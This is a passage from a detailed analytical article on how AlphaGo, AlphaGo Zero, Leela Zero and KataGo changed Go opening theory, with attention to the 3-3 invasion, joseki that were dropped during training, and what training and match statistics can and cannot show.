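Players kept using the invasion after the first wave of imitation. In 2021 resigning in sente described it as the most prominent change in Go strategy since AlphaGo, studied and played by professionals and amateurs. Idiomdrottning, a player who blogs about the game, makes a similar point in *3-3 invasion* and adds that many of AlphaGo's other ideas did not hold up under stronger programs, but this one did. According to Asia Business Daily, younger professionals were using it to their advantage in early 2024, while experienced players still found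 it unfamiliar.

It is harder to say whether professionals still play the early 3-3 invasion as often as they did at its height. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading corner pattern of the AI period rose from almost nothing to 18.7 percent of professional play shortly after strong programs became available. But the study counts exact sequences of eight moves, so invasions with different continuations fall into different patterns, and the 18.7 percent does not measure how often professionals invade at the 3-3 point. Its data also end in 2021. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found that AI had only a modest and short-lived effect on opening moves, but that is a much broader question.

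We might expect the initial enthusiasm to fade somewhat, because defenders can now prepare their answers with KataGo, whereas Ke Jie's opponents in 2017 had to work them out during the game. The initiative has also moved to the defender in two of the three common sequences. In the forum discussion *how has NN go engines changed way the top people play*, petri passes on a suggestion from a lecture that the 3-3 invasion may not be the best option, because keeping the initiative is worth more than players used to think. Others in the discussion still named new 3-3 variations as one of the obvious changes in professional openings.

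According to Yangcheng Evening News, by July 2026 professionals were spending several hours a day with AI programs and had dropped many old joseki. Players who prepare this way have little reason to avoid a move that the programs rate well, or to play it every time if an approach move is just as good. Professionals still play the early 3-3 invasion, but exactly how often they play it in 2026 is an open question.

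### The new Magic Sword variation

The Magic Sword begins with a stone on a 3-4 point. Suppose Black has C4 and White approaches at E3. Black replies with a pincer at H4, one line higher than White's stone and with two empty columns between them. This can lead to a long, complicated fight over the corner and the side.

The name comes from the swords of Muramasa, a Japanese smith. In *Tales of Old Japan* (1871), A. B. Mitford recounts the superstition that these swords hungered for lives and could not rest in their scabbards. The Swedish Go Association's page *Muramasa no yôtô* quotes both Mitford and the joseki dictionary by Ishida Yoshio, a Japanese 9-dan. Ishida called Black's combination frightening but reassured White that "he will never get a bad result" if he first checks that a ladder is favourable.

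Usually, one player gets the corner and the other gets the side. But AlphaGo, playing White, often let Black block its way out to the centre and took territory in exchange. In Baker and Fan's example, this gives Black a powerful wall, which is why most players would have rejected White's position.

AlphaGo's next move explains the choice. White approaches the wall from outside, which reduces the area the wall can influence. If Black ignores this, White may be able to attack the wall. If Black reinforces it, he has used another move on stones that were supposed to be strong already. Li Zhe made nearly the same argument about the 3-3 invasion a few weeks later.

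Both novelties therefore depend on a similar judgement about walls, but AlphaGo didn't always prefer territory. How much a wall was worth depended on whether the opponent could use it. Baker and Fan show one game in which AlphaGo let White have three corners and built influence across the whole board. In another, it played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory, which is the way to defeat according to a Go proverb. AlphaGo accepted this because the stones kept two white groups apart, and it won by gradually wearing down White's influence from above and below.

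Kim Jiseok, a leading South Korean player and the first opponent against whom AlphaGo Master tried the early invasion, soon used the new Magic Sword variation in a tournament game and won. His choice shows that a top professional trusted the variation enough to play it in competition, but one win is weak evidence that it works.

Since then, much less evidence has appeared about the variation than about the invasion. Baker and Fan give no win rates for it, and no analysis comparable to resigning in sente's KataGo analysis of the 3-3 sequences has made it a standard reference for players. The variation may be as good as the older continuation, or slightly worse. A proper test would compare the two in several whole-board positions, using long searches.

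The invasion also had far more opportunities to spread. A player can try it whenever the opponent leaves a 4-4 stone open, and even a beginner can learn the first few moves. The Magic Sword variation needs a 3-4 stone, an approach, a particular pincer and then a long series of choices by both players, so either player can avoid it.

The Magic Sword had few chances to appear in later AlphaGo games. The Online-Go catalogue reports no 3-4 joseki in the games it covers between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Zero did not open on 3-4 points in that series, and Master enclosed its own 3-4 corners by move 5, before Zero could approach them. Because the programs never reached the variation's starting position, its absence from those games does not show how they judged it.

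## Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found, favoured and dropped in training

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned to play the corners in about three days. Silver and colleagues recorded when certain human joseki first appeared in its self-play games, and which corner sequences it played most often at different stages of training. Several sequences were common for a while before others replaced them.

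A corner sequence's popularity in training depends on several things besides its quality, so a drop in how often AlphaGo Zero played a human joseki doesn't necessarily mean the joseki is bad. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), a paper on how competition produces new behaviour, comes close to treating such drops as rejections. It uses the joseki as an example of innovations that a program discovers and later discards for new ones.

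### What DeepMind recorded

DeepMind dated the first appearance of five joseki that are common in professional play, treating rotated and mirrored versions as the same.

- **5-3 point press:** one player has a stone on the 5-3 point, the opponent enters the corner beneath it, and the first player presses down from above.
- **Attach and draw back:** a player with a 3-4 stone attaches underneath an approaching stone, the opponent blocks, and the player pulls back to connect.
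- **Small avalanche:** this starts with the same attachment, but the opponent pushes down from above, which leads to a fight.
- **Knight's move pincer:** a player answers an approach with a pincer.
- **Pincer 3-3 point:** the approaching player answers the pincer by jumping into the corner at the 3-3 point.

DeepMind also looked for the most frequent corner sequence in each round of training games. It shows five that were the most frequent at some stage, plus one further variation. The six are labelled 1-1 point, 3-3 invasion, knight's move approach, one-space jump, outside attachment and 3-3 point knight's move.

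The paper describes two of these stages in words. At 10 hours AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move, almost certainly the 1-1 point in the extreme corner of the board, where a stone has only two neighbouring points and surrounds nothing. At 47 hours it favoured the 3-3 invasion, in a form that professionals also play. It later came to prefer a new variation, presumably the 3-3 point knight's move, since no other label mentions the 3-3 point.

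| Training time | What DeepMind reports |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | The program chases captures, like a human beginner |
| 10 hours | A weak corner move is the most frequent sequence |
| 19 hours | Games show the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 36 hours | The program overtakes AlphaGo Lee |
| 47 hours | The 3-3 invasion is the most frequent sequence |
| 70 hours | A balanced game with several battles and a complicated ko ends in a half-point win |

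The 3-3 sequence came 37 hours after the weak corner move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, wrongly gives the gap as ten hours. At 10 hours, the program was somewhere between capturing stones greedily, as a beginner does, and understanding the basics. By 47 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, so its preference for the 3-3 invasion deserves far more weight than its earlier preference for the 1-1 point.

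Even the favourite sequences were rare. The vertical scales on DeepMind's six frequency graphs end at between 0.045 percent and 3.5 percent. Three of them end at 0.06 percent or lower, and only one of the six sequences is the added variation. Corner play was therefore so varied that at least two sequences led all others at some stage without ever exceeding 0.06 percent.

A sequence needed to come first in only one batch of 25,000 games, or about 22 minutes of training, to count as a favourite. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in this run, which makes 196 batches.

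The vertical scales on the graphs for the five human joseki have maximums ranging from 0.0025 percent to 0.4 percent. DeepMind labels these scales only as frequency. If that means the share of all corners, the rarest of the five appeared at most two or three times in a batch of 100,000 corners. "Discovered" therefore means only that the program had played the moves at least once, not that it had adopted them.

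### The training loop

To see why a sequence rises and falls, it helps to follow the program through one round of training.

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations for each move.
2. For every position, the program stores the share of visits that each move received in the search and, once the game is over, the winner.
3. The network trains on batches of 2,048 positions, drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
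4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over and produces the next games.

In step 3, training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it.
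- π is the share of visits a move received in the search, and p is the probability the network gave that move beforehand. The sum runs over all moves.
- θ stands for the network's internal numbers, or weights. The last term, with c = 0.0001, keeps them small so that the network does not simply memorise its games.

The first term brings the network's evaluation closer to the results of games, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, which are usually better than the network's own. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

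AlphaGo Zero's training loss has no term for joseki, the standard corner sequences. If Black plays a poor corner sequence but wins through a fight on the other side of the board, the corner position is still recorded in the training data as a win for Black. Such accidents average out over many games, but a difference in win rate of a fraction of a percentage point can stay hidden for a long time.

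The loop also reacts with a delay, because the network trains on the latest 500,000 games, which cover about seven hours at the run's average speed. After the program stops playing a sequence, the network keeps training on old examples of it for several hours.

The network also changed more slowly later in the run. DeepMind cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a tenth of its initial value after 400,000 of the 700,000 training steps, and to a hundredth after 600,000. If the steps were evenly spaced, the cuts came at about 41 and 62 hours. A sequence that was popular at the end of the run may have stayed popular partly because the network was changing more slowly by then.

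The 55 percent rule also tests whole games, so a new network can pass because it reads fights better, and any changes in its corner play carry over whether or not they helped. A new network that is only as strong as the old one can also pass by luck, winning at least 221 of 400 games about one time in fifty.

### How a small edge becomes a large share

The search divides its visits by the Q + U rule that led AlphaGo Lee to Move 37. Suppose two moves, A and B, receive nearly all the visits. A has a prior of p, B has 1 − p, and A's evaluation is higher by d. The search keeps switching between the moves until their scores are about equal. After N simulations, A's share of the visits, s, then satisfies

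s − p = (d × √N / c) × s × (1 − s)

where c now stands for the exploration constant. Silver and colleagues do not give its value for AlphaGo Zero, so take AlphaGo Fan's, which was 5. With 1,600 simulations and an advantage for A of one percentage point of win rate (d = 0.02), the equation becomes

s − p = 0.16 × s × (1 − s)

If the two moves start with equal priors, A gets 54 percent of the visits. Training then raises A's prior towards 54 percent, and the next search starts from that higher prior and gives A a larger share still. If the network learned each new share perfectly, a move that started at 1 percent would reach 50 percent after about 27 rounds and 99 percent after about 57. The real network learns less exactly, so these figures only illustrate the process.

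The growth is slow at first, steep in the middle and slow again at the end. Chess openings developed similarly in AlphaZero, which learned chess as well as Go. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that the program learned basic opening moves rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, then refined them over hundreds of thousands more. AlphaZero had no 55 percent rule. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it used each new network without testing it first, so abrupt changes in the openings a program plays don't depend on one network replacing another after a match.

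The equation shows why high frequency is poor evidence of strength. A move can end up with 99 percent of the visits whether it is better by one percentage point or by ten. If the advantage is only a tenth of a point, the move's share takes nearly 300 rounds to rise from 1 to 50 percent, which is more than the number of batches in the run. A slightly better move may therefore stay rare because training ended too soon.

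If the two moves are equally good, d is zero and s equals p, so the search doesn't change their shares, and chance and earlier habits decide which move is more popular. A favourite falls by the same process in reverse. If A's evaluation drops to one percentage point below B's, A's share shrinks from 99 percent to 1 percent in about the same number of rounds, although A is still nearly as good.

### Deliberate randomness

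Left alone, this process could settle on one opening too early. The noise in the priors and the random choice of the first 30 moves work against that. The noise enters at the start of each search:

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

Here η is random noise that the program draws afresh for each position. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.03, so a few moves receive most of it. On an empty board, only about eight of the 361 points typically gain more than one percentage point of probability. The search therefore sometimes tries a move that the network has almost ruled out, but can still reject it.

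A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how randomly the program chooses its moves. The program plays a move with probability proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is the number of times its search visited that move. DeepMind set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, and close to zero for the remaining moves and throughout the 400 test games.

Frequencies from training games can therefore be misleading about how the program would play in a match. If one continuation always gets 51 percent of the visits and another gets 49, they appear about equally often in the training openings, but in a match the program would play the first one every time.

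Randomness also makes long sequences less frequent. If each move in a sequence has an 80 percent chance of being chosen, a four-move sequence will be played in full 41 percent of the time, but a twenty-move sequence only about 1 percent. DeepMind's six favourites and variations range from four to twenty moves, so their frequencies are hard to compare. A sequence also can't be more frequent than its own first few moves, so DeepMind must have had a rule for deciding where a sequence ends, but it isn't in the captions.

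### Why a dropped joseki is not a refuted one

A joseki appears only when both players choose its moves, and in self-play both sides learn at once. When White finds a better reply, Black's old sequence disappears even if Black's first moves were sound. The new version counts as a different sequence, so the old one appears to have failed. This may have happened with the 3-3 invasion, since AlphaGo Zero's later favourite seems to have been a different continuation after the same invasion. If so, the program kept the invasion and changed the moves that followed.

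A joseki can also disappear because its starting position no longer comes up. The small avalanche and "attach and draw back" need a stone on the 3-4 point, and the press needs one on the 5-3 point. In *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, a forum discussion of DeepMind's opening tool, Uberdude (2017) noted that the finished AlphaGo Zero opened only on 4-4 points. A program that opens this way never reaches these three joseki, however good they are.

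AlphaGo Zero's preference for the 4-4 point over the 3-4 point may have been very slight. According to Uberdude, AlphaGo Master estimated Black's chance of winning at 47.1 percent after a first move on the 4-4 point and 46.7 percent after one on the 3-4 point. The gap may have been larger for AlphaGo Zero, but if it was similar, a difference of less than half a percentage point was enough to remove a large part of traditional corner theory from the program's games.

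*Learning to Play* describes the later favourites as better variations. That is a fair guess for the change between 10 and 47 hours, since a stronger program usually makes better choices, but it is less safe to assume of every later change. Silver and colleagues report that playing strength rose smoothly, without the swings that earlier research on self-play had led them to expect. The favoured corner sequences kept changing while the program steadily improved, so most of these changes can't have mattered much to its overall strength.

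### Ladders came late

The fleeing stones in a ladder escape if they reach a friendly stone on their way across the board, and otherwise die at the edge. A human player can work out the outcome by repeating one simple rule.

AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only after it could handle other concepts that humans find harder, though Silver and colleagues do not say how many hours this took. Self-play gives the program no rule to repeat. To judge a ladder, its search has to follow a single sequence for dozens of moves, or its network has to learn from finished games how a stone in one corner affects a capture in the opposite one. A search of 1,600 simulations uses many of them on side branches before it reaches that depth.

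*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the open program ELF OpenGo, like AlphaGo Zero, often mishandled ladders. Both programs learned in much the same way, so their training method is probably the cause.

Several joseki are good only if a ladder works. One post in *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book* discusses a game in which the defender answered a 3-3 invasion with the double hane, although AlphaGo more often chose another move there. The writer suspected that a stone elsewhere had broken the ladder that the usual move required. A program that can't yet read ladders may drop a joseki that works or favour one that a stronger opponent would punish. AlphaGo Zero's preferences from the first day of training are therefore especially weak evidence about these joseki.

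### Predicting professional moves

Silver and colleagues also included the larger AlphaGo Zero network when they compared how well networks predicted professional moves. In a second test, the networks predicted the winner of each game. Perfect predictions would give an error of zero, and calling every game even would give an error of 0.25.

| Network | Correct professional moves | Error in predicting the winner |
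|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3 percent | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0 percent | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3 percent | 0.180 |

The self-taught networks were worse at predicting what a professional would play but better at judging who was winning. The smaller self-taught network also played much better than the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues took this as a hint that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

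The figures support this only weakly. The gap between the two 20-block networks is 5.3 percentage points, or about one move in nineteen, and the human-trained network had the advantage of having practised the very task that the test measures. Even so, it missed almost half of the moves, because professionals often choose between several good ones. The larger AlphaGo Zero network was the stronger player and agreed with professionals more often than the smaller one. If better play had led steadily away from human play, its score should have been lower. (It differed in size as well as training time, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

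The test also covers whole games, which include many forced moves that any strong player finds. Close agreement on captures and endgame moves could therefore mask a large disagreement about openings in the averages, which also don't measure agreement on particular joseki.

### Leela Zero's training games

DeepMind published its timeline for only one run. Leela Zero, which follows the AlphaGo Zero method, provides a second timeline, because volunteers trained it in public and its games are free to download. In early 2018 the forum user sorin, in *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, counted corner positions with exactly ten stones in games by 46 successive versions, dating from late December 2017 to 21 February 2018.

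The count showed three ways of continuing after a 3-3 invasion, each popular at a different time. A larger follow-up study by sorin, on the website 361points, added a fourth. The moves in the table are for an invasion at C3 under a white stone on D4. The last column is based on the KataGo analysis that resigning in sente published in 2021.

| Continuation | In Leela Zero's training games | Later judgement |
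|---|---|---|
| Textbook ending, with the exchanges on the second line | Popular early, then abandoned | Usually helps the defender's wall too much in the opening |
| AlphaGo Master's shortened version, ending with White C7 | Popular next, then rare | Largely gone from high-level openings by 2021 |
| Double hane | Very popular in the second half of the period | One of the standard choices |
| Knight's move to C6 | Found late and still rising in March 2018 | Playable, difficult, and at best slightly better |

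In the forum discussion, sorin expected the double hane to fade and Master's version, which AlphaGo seemed to prefer, to return. Another user, redreoicy, was nearly certain that Master's version had disappeared because defenders had stopped allowing it, as it was too good for the invader. redreoicy pointed out that it appeared nowhere in AlphaGo Zero's published games, and sorin checked and found that every example came from AlphaGo Master.

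It turned out that redreoicy was right. Leela Zero dropped the sequence for a good reason in this case, and players reached the same conclusion in the following years. Bill Spight, another participant, observed that the double hane was already a human joseki, so Leela Zero had tried AlphaGo's new sequence and then returned to one that professionals knew.

The larger study shows the risk of extrapolating such trends. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* examined a version from 19 March 2018. When White answered the invader's push with the simple hane at C5, the position was the seventh most common. The knight's move ranked 24th but was becoming more common, while the hane had become less common. The article predicted that the hane would disappear if Leela Zero came to play as AlphaGo did. The hane remained in use, since the double hane begins with it.

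361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) tracks corner patterns across about 110 versions of Leela Zero, with up to 1,000 games from each. The one-space enclosure, a second stone that helps to close off a 3-4 corner, rose sharply to about 2 percent of all corner patterns, dropped, recovered and then declined again. The article attributes the last decline to the two-space enclosure, which is slightly wider. The knight's move approach peaked early, nearly vanished and later became one of the most common patterns.

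According to 361points' *Patterns With One Stone Of Each Color*, a high approach from two spaces away disappeared for several versions, then came back at a steady rate of about one in 100,000 patterns. Its history among human players is similar. John Fairbairn wrote in sorin's thread that the first recorded example dates from 1824, and that the Japanese master Shuei played it when young, then gave it up for a long time.

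Invasions at the 1-1 point, underneath an opponent's 4-4 stone, also still occurred in fairly recent versions, about once in 250,000 patterns. 361points attributes this to the random choice of the first 30 moves. The move is clearly an artefact, because such a strong program would almost certainly never choose it in a serious game.

A pattern can also become rarer for reasons other than its own strength. A player with a 4-4 stone often used to add a second stone a knight's move away to protect the corner. In Leela Zero's games, this enclosure seemed to peak and then fade. 361points' *How Does LeelaZero Use Two Stones* suggests that the opponent was invading at the 3-3 point before the player had time to make the enclosure.

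### What separate training runs agree on

Leela Zero and AlphaGo developed many of the same ideas, including the early 3-3 invasion, the knight's move reply to it and the two-space enclosure. The close match surprised sorin, who wondered whether the shared patterns were "fundamental truths" or artefacts of the training algorithm.

Luck is unlikely to explain why separate runs favoured the same move. If one run favours one of two equally good moves by chance, a second run is just as likely to favour the other. But the agreement could still be an artefact of the method, because Leela Zero copied AlphaGo Zero's search and loss function. KataGo is a somewhat better check because Wu changed the training in several ways and made it take points into account as well as wins. It also ranks the 3-3 invasion highly, and professionals have continued to use the move.

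The finished AlphaGo Zero kept to 4-4 points for its first move in a corner, while Leela Zero had begun by March 2018 to try the 3-4 point more and more often. As a result, the approach to a 3-4 stone overtook the 3-3 invasion as Leela Zero's most common pattern. 361points wrote that Leela Zero might later return to the 4-4 point, as AlphaGo Zero had. This difference between two strong programs with the same training method is what one would expect if the choices are almost equal.

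AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also differed, although they shared a learning method and network design. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* compares their play after a double approach, in which a player ignores an approach to a 4-4 stone and the opponent approaches from the other side too. At one stage in the sequence that follows, Master usually connected solidly, while Zero preferred to attach a stone to one of the approaching stones, which made its position stronger on the outside and weaker in the corner. Master also played the attachment once against the Chinese professional Jiang Weijie. The difference may come from Master's training, which started from human games while Zero's did not. It may also reflect Zero's greater strength.

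### Dropped or missing joseki that players still use

Human players traditionally answered the same double approach with a wedge. The oldest example in 361points' collection is from 1881, and professionals in China, Korea and Japan were still playing it in the two years before AlphaGo Zero appeared. The wedge does not occur in any of the program's published games. 361points suspects that the resulting shape has too little room for eyes, but does not say whether AlphaGo Zero considered the wedge bad or only slightly inferior. The published games can't settle this, because in a match the program always plays the move its search visited most, so even a slightly inferior joseki would not appear.

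The case for joseki that begin from a 3-4 point is stronger. Master rated that point within half a percentage point of the 4-4 point, Leela Zero moved towards it as the program improved, and human players never gave it up. The absence of these joseki from AlphaGo Zero's games is therefore no argument against them, though some may still be unsound.

The "pincer 3-3 point" joseki survived in the AlphaGo version called Master, whose preferred sequence after a pincer was nearly the same as its direct 3-3 invasion. It would be odd to call the older joseki refuted, because human players adopted its main idea from AlphaGo more widely than any other.

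The small avalanche is harder to judge. DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on the program's self-play games, mentions it as a possible continuation that Black should avoid in one particular position, but that verdict depends on the stones elsewhere on the board. To find out whether the joseki is sound in general, an analyst would have to set it up in several ordinary openings, have KataGo search each one for a long time, and compare the loss in points with that of the alternatives. The same test would work for the 5-3 point press, because AlphaGo Zero's training games show when the press appeared but not how good it is.

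## AlphaGo Zero's finished opening style and its repeated games

AlphaGo Zero's match games are better evidence of which openings it preferred than its training games, in which it was still learning and chose its opening moves partly at random. DeepMind published 80 games with the 2017 paper, and Silver and colleagues describe them in four sets of 20.

| Set | Version of AlphaGo Zero | Games |
|---|---|---|
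| Self-play, three-day run | 20 blocks | One game by the best network from each of 20 stages |
| Self-play, 40-day run | 40 blocks | One game by the best network from each of 20 stages |
| Against AlphaGo Lee | 20 blocks, fully trained | 20 games from a match of 100 |
| Against AlphaGo Master | 40 blocks, fully trained | 20 games from a match of 100 |

Most of the self-play games come from networks still in training, so the two matches are the main evidence for the finished style. Each match used a different network, and the two networks opened differently.

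### Two finished programs

Uberdude's description of AlphaGo Zero as a program that opens only on 4-4 points fits the 40-block version, which did so against AlphaGo Master.

The description does not fit the 20-block program. In a separate discussion of the games against AlphaGo Lee, Uberdude noted that the program opened five of its ten games as Black with one stone on a 3-4 point and another on a 3-3 point. The same training method, with a smaller network and a shorter run, therefore produced a program that often used other corner points and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

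Michael Redmond noticed the 3-3 points too. In a commentary for the AGA E-Journal, he called the 20-block program unusual, especially with Black, because it took territory early and then reduced the opponent's framework.

Uberdude counted the corners each side held in the 20 published games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee. A corner counted as held if a player controlled its 2-2 and 3-3 points and had some territory there. Zero averaged about three corners and AlphaGo Lee less than one, but Zero won the 19th game by 1.5 points without holding any. In another game, discussed in the AGA E-Journal, Zero built a large framework and turned it into territory, which Redmond said was unusual in these games.

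### An opening that appeared five times

The five games that began on 3-4 and 3-3 points continued in the same way for some time. AlphaGo Zero, as Black, played R4, and AlphaGo Lee answered at D4. Black then took the 3-3 point R17, and White took D17. Black closed off the lower right with O4, two spaces from R4, and White played C11 on the left side.

Black invaded at C3 with move 7. White blocked at C4, on the side facing C11. The diagram shows the lower left corner after move 17, with *a* marking White's most common answer.

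```
      A   B   C   D   E   F   G   H   J
 7    .   .   .   a   .   .   .   .   .
 6    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
 5    .   .   .   .   17  .   .   .   .
 4    .   .   8   W   .   .   .   .   .
 3    .   .   7   9   10  12  14  16  .
 2    .   .   .   .   11  13  15  .   .
 1    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

Black pushed at D3, and White bent around the end of the black stones at E3. Black then bent underneath at E2. White extended to F3, and both players continued to the right, with Black on the second line and White on the third.

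By traditional standards, Black does badly here, because each second-line stone adds little territory while each white stone lengthens a wall facing the centre. But the wall is weak where D4 and E3 touch only diagonally. Black already has D3, so a black stone on E4 would cut them apart. Black's move 17 at E5 prepares that cut, and Black's stone on O4 limits what White can build along the lower side.

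AlphaGo Master's shortened 3-3 invasion had left out a second-line exchange to avoid strengthening White. Here AlphaGo Zero played three moves in a row on the second line and then attacked the wall it had helped White build. AlphaGo Zero won all five games with this sequence, but its opponent lost all 100 games of the match, so those wins are weak evidence of the sequence's quality.

### Ignored approaches and the double approach

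361points had the impression that AlphaGo Zero ignored approaches to its corners more often than Master did. Ignoring an approach gives the opponent two moves in a row in that corner, so it only makes sense if the move elsewhere is worth more than the damage.

In about five of the 20 games against AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero ignored an approach, so Lee could invade at the 3-3 point. Zero had ways to limit the damage. Whenever Lee invaded, Zero answered with a hane that it immediately sacrificed to capture the invading stone. Black got territory and two secure eyes, and White got outside influence. When Lee slid into the corner along the edge instead, Zero took the 3-3 point itself and lived there.

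After a double approach, AlphaGo Zero preferred an attachment where Master usually connected. If Black's corner stone is on Q16 and one of the approaching white stones is on R14, the connection is at R16 and the attachment at Q14. The published games include several continuations after Q14:

- White plays forcing moves in the corner and develops the right side, treating R14 as a stone it can give up.
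- White takes firm control of the corner, while Black captures a stone and develops the right side.
- White plays elsewhere twice. Black captures one of the approaching stones and then takes the corner as well.

In the first two, Black gives up some or all of the corner for a better position on the outside. The choice between Q14 and R16 therefore depends partly on how useful outside stones would be, and a player could reasonably choose either. In Master's one game with Q14, Jiang Weijie answered with a hane at Q13.

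### Redmond's objection

In the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond pointed out that the 20 games against Master had practically only two openings, one when Zero had Black and one when Master did. Each opening stayed the same for about 20 moves.

This bothered Redmond because Master had varied its openings before. In its 60 online games against professionals, it opened on a 3-4 point in about a quarter of its games as Black, and the version that played Ke Jie sometimes did too. Redmond wondered whether Zero's opponent was the same Master, and if so, why it no longer varied its play. He expected the difference in estimated win rate between the openings to be extremely small and to have little or no effect on the match result. He thought the games would have been much more valuable if DeepMind had let Master vary its play.

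The games differed after the opening. In later commentaries for the American Go Association, Redmond said some were decided by half a point, and he wondered whether Master had misread a 60-move life-and-death sequence. In another game, covered by the AGA E-Journal, he thought Master had opened well and then played one bad move that turned the game. He said Master made a mistake fairly early in yet another game but had chances to win later. These accounts support his view that the choice of opening did not decide the match.

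### Why Master repeated itself

The first move of a game is the clearest case because the opponent has not yet played. If Master's first stone varied in the online games, either DeepMind changed how it ran the program between games or the program's choice was partly random.

A run of identical first moves could happen by chance, but a run of identical openings is very unlikely to. If Black had a favourite for each of its first ten moves and played it 80 percent of the time, it would play all ten favourites in about one game in nine. The probability of this happening in ten games in a row would be about two in ten billion.

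The most likely explanation is that Master always played the move its search had visited most often, as AlphaGo Zero did in the test games between successive networks. Silver and colleagues do not report the setting used in the match against Master. They do identify the opponent as the program that won the 60 online games, so a change of settings is a simpler explanation than a different version of Master.

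David Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, explained that programs of this kind usually play the most visited move rather than the one with the highest value, because a high average from a few simulations may only mean that the search has not yet found the refutation. Wu added that a little randomness makes a program harder to exploit. That would have been a good reason for DeepMind to vary Master's openings against professionals, who could have prepared for a program that always opened the same way.

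The equation relating a move's share of the visits to a small lead in evaluation also shows how much this setting matters. With equal priors, an exploration constant of 5 and a lead of 0.4 percentage points in win rate, the better move gets the following shares.

| Simulations | Visits to the better move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 52 percent |
| 240,000, about one minute | 67 percent |
| 10 million | 91 percent |

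If the program chose moves in proportion to their visits after a one-minute search, it would play the slightly weaker move in a third of its games, but if it always chose the most visited move, it would never play the weaker one. With the same evaluations, it would appear flexible under the first rule and appear to have rejected an almost equally good move under the second.

The calculation leaves out the randomness in the search. With equal priors and such a small gap, a second search might well favour the other move, so Master should have switched between them occasionally. An uneven prior makes switching less likely. A move with a 90 percent prior still gets about 75 percent of the visits after a minute, even when the search rates it 0.4 points below the alternative. Master's training tended to produce uneven priors because it turned small advantages into large shares of the visits.

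Small random effects in the search probably also explain why the games diverged after about 20 moves. Sooner or later, two moves will be so close in value that these effects decide which is played, and the games differ from then on.

Master's narrow repertoire against Zero is therefore probably an artefact of how DeepMind ran the match. Master may have preferred the moves it repeated, but the games can't show how strongly. The 20 games provide little more information about openings than two games would.

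### What the teaching tool adds

In December 2017 DeepMind released the *AlphaGo Teaching Tool*, which directly shows the size of such preferences. It covers 6,000 opening sequences taken from 231,000 human games and 75 games that AlphaGo played against humans. It gives Master's estimate of Black's win rate after each move, based on a separate search of 10 million simulations.

The table shows some examples, mostly from Uberdude's study of the tool. The numbers are Black's win rates, so lower numbers are better for White.

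| Decision | Master's preference | Alternative | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's first move | 4-4 point, 47.1 | 3-4 point, 46.7 | 0.4 |
| Black closes off a 3-4 corner | Two-space enclosure, 46.7 | Small knight's move, 45.7 | 1.0 |
| White's third move in an online game | Close off a corner, 44.7 | Approach Black's corner, 46.0 | 1.3 |
| Black answers an approach | Approach a white corner | Pincer | About 2 |
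| White's third move in the same online game | Close off a corner, 44.7 | Split the upper side, 47.8 | 3.1 |
| Black continues a joseki after a pincer | Slide on the second line, 43 | Usual hane and connection, 39 | 4 |

The gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two first moves is smaller than the error in the estimates. In the online game from the table, Black's estimated win rate falls from 47.1 percent after the first move to 46.6 percent after White's reply. If the estimates were accurate, it could not fall, because the first figure already assumes that White will play the best reply. The two estimates must therefore together be off by at least half a percentage point.

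Master's own choices also varied by more than 0.4 points. In the same game, it played an enclosure that the tool rates 0.7 points worse than the best one. In the forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, another player found that Master had not always chosen the tool's best move in a game against Ke Jie. DeepMind may have added randomness in the online games, or Master's searches may have been shorter than the tool's. DeepMind warns that AlphaGo might pick a different move of similar value if the search ran again.

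Even if the difference of 0.4 percentage points were real, it would be worth only about a fifth of one win over the 50 or so games in which Master had Black against Zero. Detecting a gap that small from results alone, at two standard errors, would take about 125,000 games with each opening. This supports Redmond's guess that the choice had almost no effect on the match.

A gap of three points is much more informative, and about 2,200 games with each move would be enough to detect it. dhu163, a British amateur, used roughly this threshold, trusting the tool only when it rated one move at least three points better. The lower rating for splitting the upper side can also be explained, because Black already had stones in both upper corners and a white stone at K17, halfway between them, would endanger neither group. Black could ignore it and take a large point elsewhere. When White had another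 chance to split the side two moves later, the tool still rated it 2.1 points worse.

The large gap in the last row of the table depends on a single reply. After the usual joseki, a hane and connection, Black's win rate is four points lower than after the slide only if White crawls on the second line. If White makes the normal solid connection instead, Black's win rate rises by about five points and is slightly better than after the slide. In the database that Uberdude consulted, White had made the solid connection more than 2,400 times and the crawl only 36 times.

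The estimates are also for games in which Master plays both sides. Bill Spight pointed out that nobody knew how often Master was wrong when it rated one move two points above another, and that AlphaGo Zero, the stronger program, might have rated the other move higher.

### Komi and scoring

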